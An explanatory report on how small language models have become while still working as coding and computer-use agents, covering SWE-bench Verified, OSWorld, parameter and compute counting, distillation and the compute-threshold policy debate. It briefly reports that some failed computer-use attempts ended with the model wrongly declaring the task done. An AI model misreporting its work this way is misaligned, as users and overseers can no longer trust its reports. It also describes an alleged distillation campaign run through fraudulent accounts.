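# The falling model size needed for working coding and computer-use agents, 2023 to 2026

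## How agents are tested and how a model's size is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it finishes the task. Language models vary enormously in size, which developers usually measure by counting parameters, the numbers set during training. This report examines how small a model can be and still do real work as an agent, and whether that minimum is fixed.

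The smallest size known to be enough for a working agent has fallen considerably in three years. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained two models for software repair, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. Each resolved 0.70% of the bug reports and feature requests in their test. In July 2026 a laboratory at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released a general-purpose agent with 3 billion parameters by one way of counting. Its technical report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), reports a score of 63.6% on a cleaned-up and somewhat easier version of that test. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it and train it further.

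This matters for compute caps, rules that would forbid training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations. A cap meant to prevent dangerous agents works only while training them takes more computation than the cap allows, so it can stop working as the minimum computation needed falls.

### The agent's loop

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a short bug report from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user gives the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" to a function called kernS and gets an error, because the function uses a variable named kern before giving it a value. An agent with that report in front of it might go through these steps:

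1. It reads the report and searches the project for "kernS". The search returns a file name and a line number.
2. It opens the file and finds a route through the function that never sets the variable.
3. It edits the code so that every route sets it.
4. It runs the user's example and then the project's existing tests. If something fails, the error message comes back as the next result and the agent edits again.
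5. It submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add.

The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, gives the model its tools, runs its commands, returns the results and determines when the attempt ends. The harness in *SWE-agent* (2024) supplies a file viewer, a file editor, a search system and a component that manages how much of the earlier exchange stays in the model's input. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every action and result.

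Computer-use agents run the same loop, but their actions are mouse clicks and keystrokes, and the results are screenshots. At each step, a weak model can recover from an earlier mistake or get stuck. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, found that one 8-billion-parameter model's failed attempts ran 2.8 times as long as its successful ones and contained far more repeated actions. Some failed attempts ended with the model wrongly declaring the task done.

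### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, report problems (issues) and propose changes to the code (pull requests). Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The average project has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the average human fix changes 33 lines, so a large part of the task is finding the right place to edit.

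The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests that decide the result. Once it submits a patch, the scoring program applies it and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the bug is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they show whether the patch broke anything else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. For the SymPy bug, the deciding check is one line confirming that kernS returns the right expression for the user's own input.

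Many of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them, with three developers on each task, and discarded 68.3%, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests could reject a valid fix. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. The developers judged that 196 of these would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counted 231 of the 500 tasks from the web framework Django alone. A high score therefore shows skill at fairly short repairs in a few famous Python projects.

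The screening also missed some flawed tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put their share at 5 to 10%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests a higher share. Engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole test. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce some of the human fixes or task descriptions from memory. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the test and recommends a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Developers of small models, including Nanbeige's, kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, so the test remains the practical way to compare those models.

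### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the matching test for computer use. It has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu version of Linux, in programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. A typical task is to copy the last two slides in a presentation that is already open. The agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset after each attempt. It receives a screenshot, a text listing of what is on the screen, or both, and responds with a line of code that moves the mouse, clicks or types. The attempt ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments).

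A script then checks the final state of the machine, such as the saved file or the browser's cookies, not how the agent reached it. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different checking functions. Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because they ask for a feature the program lacks, and the agent passes those by giving up. Computer science students who did not know the programs completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. The best model of early 2024 completed 12.24%, and no model that worked from screenshots alone exceeded 6%.

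OSWorld scores need a date because the test keeps changing. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a revision that dealt with about 300 reported problems, including websites that had changed and checks that rejected correct answers. Epoch AI found that the maintainers had since altered about another 10% of the instructions, and that about 10% of tasks still had serious errors. It also found that about 15% of tasks need only a typed command line, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. A model that codes well can therefore score well even if it isn't very good at using a mouse. Scores also depend on the step limit. In XLANG Lab's runs, o3's score rose from 9.1% to 23.0% as the limit increased.

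Several agents now score high on this test. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%, above the students' result on the 2024 version. But the test's tasks are short, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces 108 longer ones, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent in its experiments completed 20.6% of them.

### The competence floor

The competence floor is the smallest model, or the least training compute, that reaches a given score on a given agent test at a given date. The harness, which is the program around the model, also has to be specified. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's score on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. To make comparisons fairer, the maintainers of SWE-bench offer a ranking in which every model uses the same minimal harness, with only a command line, but they caution that scores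 from its first and second major versions may not be comparable.

The recorded floor is an upper bound on the true floor. If a 3-billion-parameter model reaches the stated score, the true floor is 3 billion or lower. A failure by a 1-billion-parameter model shows only that this model, trained in this way, was not good enough. For a fixed test and score, the recorded floor can only fall or stay the same, unless an earlier result turns out to be wrong.

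Saying that a small agent "works" is also too vague, since the two models of 2023 solved only roughly 16 of 2,294 tasks. The rest of this report uses two scores on SWE-bench Verified as markers, 30% (150 of the 500 tasks) and 60% (300 tasks). Neither score is special. The lower one is just under the 33.2% that OpenAI measured for its GPT-4o model in August 2024 with the best harness it tried. The higher one is below the 70.0% to 76.8% that the top ten models scored in February 2026 in the single-harness ranking that Willison reported. Both can be reached despite the benchmark's flawed tasks. The choice between them matters a good deal, because four of the five small models that *Nanbeige4.2-3B* compares pass 30% but only one passes 60%.

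### Counting parameters

Developers count parameters in different ways, so a label such as "4B" can mean different things. Total parameters are all the numbers in the model. Non-embedding parameters leave out the embedding table, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into numbers the model can process. This table can be half of a small model but is a small fraction of a very large one. The parameter counts below come from *Nanbeige4.2-3B*. The Qwen models are from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Gemma models are from Google. The last column is calculated at two bytes per parameter, a common storage format.

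| Model | Total parameters | Non-embedding parameters | Memory for the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 4B | 3B | about 8 GB |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5B | 4B | about 10 GB |
| Gemma4-E4B | 8B | 4B | about 16 GB |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10B | 8B | about 20 GB |
| Gemma4-12B | 12B | 10B | about 24 GB |

Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B are the same size by one count, but Gemma4-E4B is 60% larger by the other. Neither of Qwen3.5-9B's counts matches the 9 billion in its name.

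A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its size can therefore be given as total parameters or as active parameters, which are the ones it uses for a given token. A model with 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, but needs as much memory as a 30-billion-parameter one. Whether it counts as small depends on whether arithmetic or memory is the limiting resource.

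Memory use also depends on more than the parameter count. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen cuts the figures in the table to a quarter but lowers quality somewhat. A running model also stores intermediate results for all the text it has read so far, which grows with every step an agent takes. Nanbeige4.2-3B needs extra memory for these results because it sends each token through the same stack of layers twice, to get more out of few parameters, and stores separate results for each pass. Its developers tried sharing one store between the passes, which halved that part of the memory, but went back to two because the model performed worse. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that the released version was unusable on Apple computers until its bugs were fixed, and that running out of memory could permanently reduce the memory available to the program.

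### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the usual estimate. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, or 4. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

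C ≈ 6ND.

Training a standard model with 3 billion parameters on 28 trillion tokens, the same figures as Nanbeige4.2-3B, would take an estimated 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (28 × 10¹²), or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model of the same size on 2.8 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth as much, even though the two models have the same parameter count.

The formula assumes that each token uses each parameter once, so for a mixture-of-experts model, N should count only the active parameters. Nanbeige's double pass roughly doubles the estimate, to about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) discusses this threshold as a trigger for oversight.

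Researchers also disagree about what N should include. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, whereas the 2022 "Chinchilla" study counted all parameters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that leaving the table out can bias estimates, particularly for small models. For Nanbeige4.2-3B, counting all 4 billion parameters raises the compute estimate by a third. That difference is small compared with a tenfold difference in training data, but it means compute figures for small models are reliable only to within about a factor of two.

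### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and usually accounts for most of the compute. The model reads trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it, picking up grammar, facts and programming languages. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of compute, the best predictions come from a large model that stops training early. Makers of small agents instead train a small model for much longer. Nanbeige4.2-3B was trained on more than 9,000 tokens for every non-embedding parameter, which takes a lot of compute but produces a model small enough to run on a personal computer.

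Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples, which for an agent are whole trajectories of successful bug fixes or office tasks. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and rewards for successes, such as a patch that passes the tests, strengthen the behavior that led to them. Post-training has traditionally used little compute for what it adds. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in most cases, and cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute.

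Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can learn to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, or it can imitate text that the teacher generated, including the teacher's trajectories as an agent. Distillation can happen in either stage of training. It makes training compute harder to count, because 6ND for the student leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and to generate the teacher's examples.

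## Four views on whether there is a fixed minimum

The recorded floor can only fall or stay level, so the record alone cannot show whether anything will stop it from falling. Researchers and policy writers have suggested four answers. Better methods may keep lowering the minimum. Training compute may limit how far the minimum can fall, even while models shrink. Small agents may get their skill from larger models, in which case the minimum depends on those models. Small agents may also be good only at the kinds of task in familiar tests. Most of these writers were discussing regulation or language models in general, not small agents, and some accept more than one answer.

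### The minimum keeps falling

Training a model to a given level of performance tends to get cheaper quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

They trace such drops to two causes. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b, and the price of hardware determines how large that budget is: b = f_h(i). The budget then produces a level of performance p, and the quality of the algorithms determines how high: p = f_a(b). Together these give

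p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As chips get cheaper, more people can afford to train models up to a rule's FLOP limit, but the limit still permits the same models. As algorithms improve, they get more skill out of each operation, so a model below the limit can do what previously took a model above it.

Pilz and colleagues call the falling price of a given level of performance the access effect. In their illustration, a large company is the first to train a model with some new capability. Further efficiency gains make that capability available to a mid-sized company and eventually to an individual. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimated a similar trend in model size, with the number of parameters needed for a given score on five general benchmarks halving about every 3.3 months.

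The same gains also help the companies that spend the most, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. If everyone gets the improvements, the biggest spenders stay ahead and usually encounter new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues therefore think that overseeing those companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that governments should use that time to prepare defenses.

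Their main exception is a task with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost no room to improve and everyone else catches up. SWE-bench Verified has a ceiling too, because some of its tasks are faulty. A small agent can catch up with the leaders there and still be behind them on harder work.

Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team make a more radical case in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025). They argue that regulators could handle more efficient pre-training by updating their thresholds from time to time, but that developers have also changed what they spend compute on. A single FLOP total therefore now leaves out or misjudges much of what makes a model capable.

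One problem is that some operations improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1-high model scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, which Epoch AI believes was its starting point. The extra training, which taught the model to reason at length, probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference.

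Rules for counting training compute usually omit the compute that went into a distilled model's teacher and into reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Some also omit the compute used to write artificial training text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 came to about 25% of the pre-training budget. A good harness also adds skill after training, so measures of training compute don't include its effect.

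Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing first in the models that use the most compute, so a compute threshold can still help regulators decide which models to examine. This holds even if the threshold is quite bad at guaranteeing that everything below it is harmless.

### Training compute still sets the minimum

A developer can make a model smaller without reducing the compute needed to train it. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 3 billion parameters on 28 trillion tokens. If the two are equally good agents, the minimum parameter count has fallen tenfold while the minimum training compute has not changed.

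Heim and Koessler think regulators should watch compute rather than parameter count, because compute is harder to manipulate. A mixture-of-experts design can raise the parameter count considerably without a matching rise in capability, and pruning can remove parameters from a finished model with little loss. Compute also reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. Heim and Koessler still rate its correlation with risk as only medium, compared with low to medium for parameter count.

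Heim and Koessler base their case on scaling laws, the observed links between more training compute and lower prediction error, which tends to bring more capability. A developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold will get a worse model if the architecture and training method stay the same. More efficient methods weaken this link over time, but Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust.

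They also doubt that post-training will let a model "leapfrog" several generations of growth in compute, partly because some post-training methods work better on larger models. The o1 result fits poorly with that 2024 forecast, since a little extra training produced a very large gain. But o1 started from a strong pre-trained model, and Epoch AI agrees that reasoning training depends on having one. It is still unclear how strong the pre-trained model has to be for small agents.

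*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, describes arithmetic as a skill that seemed to need a minimum amount of training compute. The smaller models that OpenAI trained while developing GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic. Accuracy rose well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP and kept improving with more compute.

Some researchers argue that all-or-nothing scoring produces sudden jumps in measured ability, because a nearly correct sum gets the same zero as a wild guess. SWE-bench also scores patches this way. A small agent that suddenly starts passing SWE-bench tasks may have been improving steadily before that, so the apparent minimum size may partly reflect how strict the test is.

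Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as an initial filter, after which tests of a model's actual capabilities determine what its developer must do. Compute tracks prediction error, error tracks capability and capability tracks risk, but each link is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous. A filter can still be useful if it misses the occasional capable model, but their argument doesn't support a compute cap, which depends on there being no dangerous models below it.

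### Small agents borrow their skill from large ones

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, set out this view in a July 2024 post that Willison reproduced on his blog. Models, Karpathy wrote, "have to first get larger before they can get smaller". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting whatever appears on the internet, so the model spends much of its capacity memorizing.
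2. Examples of good thinking do appear in that text, but they come mixed with facts, and a small model can't absorb everything in order to get at them.
3. A large model can, and it can then rewrite the text into cleaner examples.
4. A smaller model learns from the cleaner examples, and each generation helps to prepare data for the next.

Karpathy imagined that this would end in a "perfect training set" that would make even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, strong by the standards of 2024, though it might lack some chemistry knowledge. According to The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again*, he bet that "very very small" models would think reliably. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that any small model at that time was "almost certainly distilled".

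Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model, as an example of how much compute distillation can save. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. The compute needed fell by 97% if only the student's training is counted, but rose to 103% of the original if the teacher's is included. Both figures are valid, because a developer who already has the teacher needs only the 3% and can use the same teacher to train many students, while a developer starting with nothing must train both models.

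In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges focused on agentic coding and tool use, while Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered computer use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax wanted the strongest teacher model available.

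Anthropic concludes that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on skills taken from American models. Anthropic competes with the laboratories and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines, and it published no measurement of how much their models gained. Its accusation also concerns rival developers generally, not small agents. The accusation is good evidence that developers want trajectories from stronger models, but weaker evidence that they need them.

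Karpathy doesn't quite claim that the minimum falls only while large models exist. On his account, large models are needed to produce the training data, but data can be stored and copied. If every large model disappeared, developers could still train small agents on saved trajectories, and the small agents already released would keep working. Further improvement might stop, because developers would have no better teacher model to train them with. So a cap on large training runs could plausibly slow the fall in the minimum but would not reverse it.

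### Small agents are narrow

Some people who describe small agents as narrow recommend building them that way. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia researchers, argues that most agents do a few specialized tasks repeatedly, with little variation. It says the instructions and harness restrict a large general model to a small part of what it can do, so a model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, fine-tuned for that part, should be good enough and much cheaper. One of its examples is Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that surpassed GPT-4o at calling tools.

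The paper also sets out the objection that the larger of two models of the same generation will always understand language in general better, and so will do better even on a narrow task. It proposes a system in which small models would handle routine steps and a large one would be called when a job needs general reasoning or open-ended conversation. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that also favors small models, reserves large ones for complicated chains of reasoning, safety-critical judgments and long documents.

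This argument suits jobs such as turning customer requests into a fixed format. Repairing unfamiliar software is much less repetitive, so an agent that does it well would seem to need more than the narrow competence the Nvidia paper describes. The pessimistic version of the view holds that small agents lack this broader competence. On this account, they match large agents on well-known tests because their developers trained them for similar tasks, and they would fall behind elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues describe a commercial reason to expect this. Smaller developers cannot beat the leaders in general, so they specialize, and by 2023 several had models that trailed GPT-4 on broad tests but beat it in niches such as finance.

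None of these writers quite states the pessimistic version. The closest support is a finding in Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, excluding those whose answers a model could work out. Many ask when a little-known institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one real paper, system, employer or co-author.

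Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers closely tracked size, rising by a roughly constant amount each time the parameter count doubled. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the share better than active parameters did. Among 100 models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by about 0.1 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if knowledge had become more compact at the pace the *Densing Law* trend implies.

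Li concludes that skills such as reasoning and following instructions fit into ever fewer parameters but factual knowledge does not, and that popular benchmarks mostly measure the skills. A small model can therefore match a large one on those benchmarks and still know far less. Li's conclusion implies that small models will continue to lack this knowledge however well developers train them, but it doesn't establish that small agents fail at unfamiliar work, because fixing a bug rarely requires obscure facts.

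### How much a 3-billion-parameter model can store

The limit on how much knowledge a model can store is also the best argument for a fixed minimum size. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit by training models on invented biographies. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, so a model could only answer questions about these details from memory.

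Random choice also makes the information easy to count. A fact with n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits to store, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. The biographies allowed 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 birth dates, or about 16 bits, and 300 universities, or about 8 bits. The five random facts take roughly 47 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li increased the number of people until a model could no longer store all the facts, and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter across models of different sizes and shapes.

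For a model with 3 billion parameters, the calculation is

2 × (3 × 10⁹) = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or 0.75 gigabytes. That would be enough for well over 100 million of the invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so the model could in principle hold at least two-fifths of it.

A real model would hold less, because the 2-bit figure applies only when each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, and rarer facts take up more room. Compressing the finished model to four bits per parameter also destroys much of its stored knowledge, although compressing it to eight bits does no measurable harm. Bojie Li cites a separate study with a higher capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. The range for a 3-billion-parameter model is as follows:

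| Condition | Bits per parameter | Storage in a 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 0.75 GB |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 0.38 GB |
| Compressed to four bits per parameter | 0.7 | 0.26 GB |
| Higher estimate cited by Bojie Li | 3.6 | 1.35 GB |

Low-quality training data can reduce these amounts further. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one part useful text and seven parts junk, with each useful fact appearing 100 times, its capacity for useful facts shrank by a factor of 20. Adding a marker to the useful text, like a web address that identifies a Wikipedia page, cut the loss to a factor of two. Better data can therefore help a small model use its full capacity, but nothing in these experiments raised that capacity much above 2 bits per parameter.

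If a job requires an agent to memorize a fixed amount of factual information, its model has a minimum size. If a model can store at most 2 bits per parameter, memorizing K bits takes at least K/2 parameters, however the model is trained. A job that required 10 billion bits would need a model with at least 5 billion parameters.

K is hard to find. Allen-Zhu and Li did not estimate it for software repair or computer use, and their measure covers facts, not skills such as tracing an error through a program. Bojie Li treats a model's parameters as divided among facts, procedures and language, and only the share for facts has a lower bound of this kind. The argument therefore shows that any job with facts to memorize has some minimum, but not whether the minimum for a coding agent is 3 billion parameters or 30 million.

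### What changes when an agent can look things up

An agent's model does not have to store all the information the agent uses. To repair SymPy in the earlier example, the model must have learned Python and some idea of where bugs usually occur, but the agent can search the project's code on disk for the part it needs.

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) support this reply mathematically in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*. They show that the parameter count limits how many facts a model can memorize. They also prove that a model that can query an outside store can recall an unlimited number of facts using a small, fixed mechanism, because it only has to learn how to query the store. In their controlled experiments, models that used tools consistently outperformed those that memorized.

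*T1* (2025) contains a similar proof about checking sums. A model without tools has to store a table of which sums are correct, and the information in that table grows with the cube of M, which sets the table's size. A model with a calculator doesn't have to store any of that information. So for an agent with good tools, K may be a small fraction of the facts its work involves.

The minimum is probably above zero. An agent won't know to search for a concept, library or buried menu setting it has never encountered. Each search also uses a step and fills some of the model's limited working memory. Karpathy told Patel he would like a "cognitive core" that keeps the methods of thinking and looks up obscure facts. He said it would still need some basic knowledge, because a model that looks up everything "can't think in [its] head".

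Karpathy guessed that such a core would need about a billion parameters. Patel was surprised that he didn't go lower, given how fast models had been shrinking, and Karpathy conceded that it might get a little smaller. His estimate is an intuition and does not come from the 2-bit calculation. Together, the two arguments suggest that a minimum exists but may be much smaller than today's small agents, particularly on tasks where the agent can search for what it needs.

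### The questions that divide the views

Evidence for one view does not necessarily count against the others, because the same small agent could be cheap to train, get its skill from a larger model and work only on a narrow range of tasks. The views differ on four factual questions.

**Has size fallen?** Every view allows for a fall in size, but the amount matters. If only active parameters fell, the model could still store as many facts as before. If the size needed to score 30% on SWE-bench Verified fell but the size needed to score 60% did not, that would suggest small models had learned only the easier repairs.

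Comparing the total training FLOP of models that reached the same score at different dates would show whether training compute has fallen along with model size. If the newer model is a tenth of the size but trained on ten times the data, its compute is roughly unchanged, and Heim and Koessler are right that parameters are the wrong measure to track. If its total compute is also much lower, any fixed threshold is becoming less effective.

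**Where does the skill come from?** A small agent that learned from human-written text and its own attempts, without help from a larger model, would show that such help is convenient but not necessary. If developers can't produce one without a large loss in performance, the compute used to train the larger model should count toward the total needed to produce the small agent.

Researchers can test whether a small agent's skill carries over beyond SWE-bench Verified by comparing it with a large agent that scores about the same on that benchmark. They can give both agents newer bugs, other programming languages or much longer jobs, and see whether the small one does worse.

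## How small coding agents have become

The model size needed to score 30% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, has fallen, and so has the size needed to score 60%. Kimi-Dev-72B, with 72 billion parameters, reached 60% in June 2025. Nanbeige4.2-3B passed 60% in July 2026 with 3 billion. How quickly the size has fallen is less certain, because developers have tested their models in different harnesses and allowed them different numbers of attempts.

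### Baselines from 2023 and 2024

Jimenez and colleagues trained two SWE-Llama models in 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and each resolved 0.70% of the original test. A search program picked out files with wording similar to the issue, and the model wrote a patch from those files in one attempt. It could not open other files or run code, so it was not working as an agent. Claude 2, the best model in the comparison, resolved only 1.96%, so small size doesn't explain much of the SWE-Llama models' failure.

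Picking the wrong files explains more of the failures. On almost half of the tasks, the search program found none of the files that the human fix had changed, even with room for 27,000 tokens of code. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied exactly those files, the 13-billion-parameter model resolved 91 tasks and Claude 2 resolved 110.

Small models were still scoring close to zero in August 2024, when Tim Dettmers of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI started work on coding agents. He found that small open-weight models were bad at copying. A model would request a function under a slightly wrong name, get an error and try something else. Dettmers changed the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, so that it looked up the closest real name. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's SWE-bench score from about 0% to 7%. Adding the closing tags that the model left off its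 tool calls raised the score to 14%, and more such repairs raised it to 24%. GPT-4o scored about 25% in the harnesses of the time. Dettmers doesn't specify which version of SWE-bench he used, so his 24% can't be listed as a record, but the improvement suggests that much of small models' early failure came from their harnesses.

In November 2024, *Lingma SWE-GPT* (2024) introduced what it describes as the first open model to pass 30% on SWE-bench Verified. Its harness had the model study the project, locate the fault and then write the patch. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 30.2% and the 7-billion-parameter version 18.2%. Their base models had scored 25.4% and 5.8% in the same harness, so the smaller one gained much more from the extra training. Three runs of the larger version scored 30.2%, 29.0% and 30.2%, an average of 29.8%, which is just under 30%.

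A month later, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) reported lower scores with OpenHands, a freer harness that gives the model a command line and a file editor and leaves the planning to the model. After training, models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 10.6%, 16.4% and 20.6%. The 7-billion-parameter model often got stuck, repeating the same action three times in a row on 39.6% of the tasks before training and 21.0% after.

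The harness accounts for part of the difference. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 3.0% in OpenHands and 19.0% in MoatlessTools, which restricts the model to a fixed workflow.

### The first models past 60%

By April 2025 a 32-billion-parameter model had clearly passed 30%. *SWE-AGILE* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists results from two projects that trained models on large numbers of practice bugs. At 32 billion parameters, R2E-Gym reached 34.4% and SWE-smith reached 40.2%, but their 7-billion-parameter versions reached only 19.0% and 15.2%, respectively.

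Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI and the OpenHands developers, followed in mid-2025. *Devstral* (2025) reports a score of 46.8% with up to three attempts at each task, and 43.0% on the first attempt. In the same harness and with the same number of attempts, the model also beat Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, which are about 10 and 28 times its size.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi-Dev-72B in June 2025. As Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, explain, its 60.4% came from a fixed workflow:

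1. The model finds the file at fault and writes a patch, 40 separate times.
2. It writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. The workflow discards any test that does not fail on the original code.
3. The workflow runs every patch against every remaining test.
4. It submits the patch with the highest score.

The score of patch i is

S_i = FP_i / F + PP_i / P.

F is the number of checks that fail on the original code, and FP_i is the number of those that pass after the patch. P is the number of checks that pass on the original code, and PP_i is the number of those that still pass after the patch. A patch that passes every check scores 2.

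With one patch and one test, Kimi-Dev-72B scored 48.0%. Yang and colleagues also trained it as an agent that chooses its own actions, and in that form it scored 48.6%. It passed 60% only by producing 40 patches and 40 tests and choosing among the candidates. SWE-Swiss, a 32-billion-parameter model, reached 58.2% by a similar method, so 72 billion parameters was probably more than the task required.

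OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from August 2025, may have passed 60% with only about 20 billion total parameters. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 60.7% and the larger gpt-oss-120b at 62.4%, both in OpenAI's own harness. But *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) lists gpt-oss-120b at only 26.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with just a command line. That 36-point difference makes the smaller model's 60.7% hard to compare with anyone else's result.

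In September 2025, Olmedo, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, used mini-SWE-agent to test two much smaller models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 18.6%. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.8%, up from 4.0% before training and slightly above gpt-oss-120b. When given 100 attempts at each bug, the larger of the two fixed 60.2% of the bugs at least once, more than twice the share it fixed on a typical attempt.

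### From 8 billion parameters to 3 billion

In January 2026, *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues) reported that its 8-billion-parameter model, SERA-8B, averaged 31.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The best other model of that size in their comparison, Nex-N1-8B, scored 20.3%.

Developers can miss such results when they compare their models with others. Lian and colleagues called their 24.1% a new standard for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, although SERA-8B had scored over seven points higher some months earlier.

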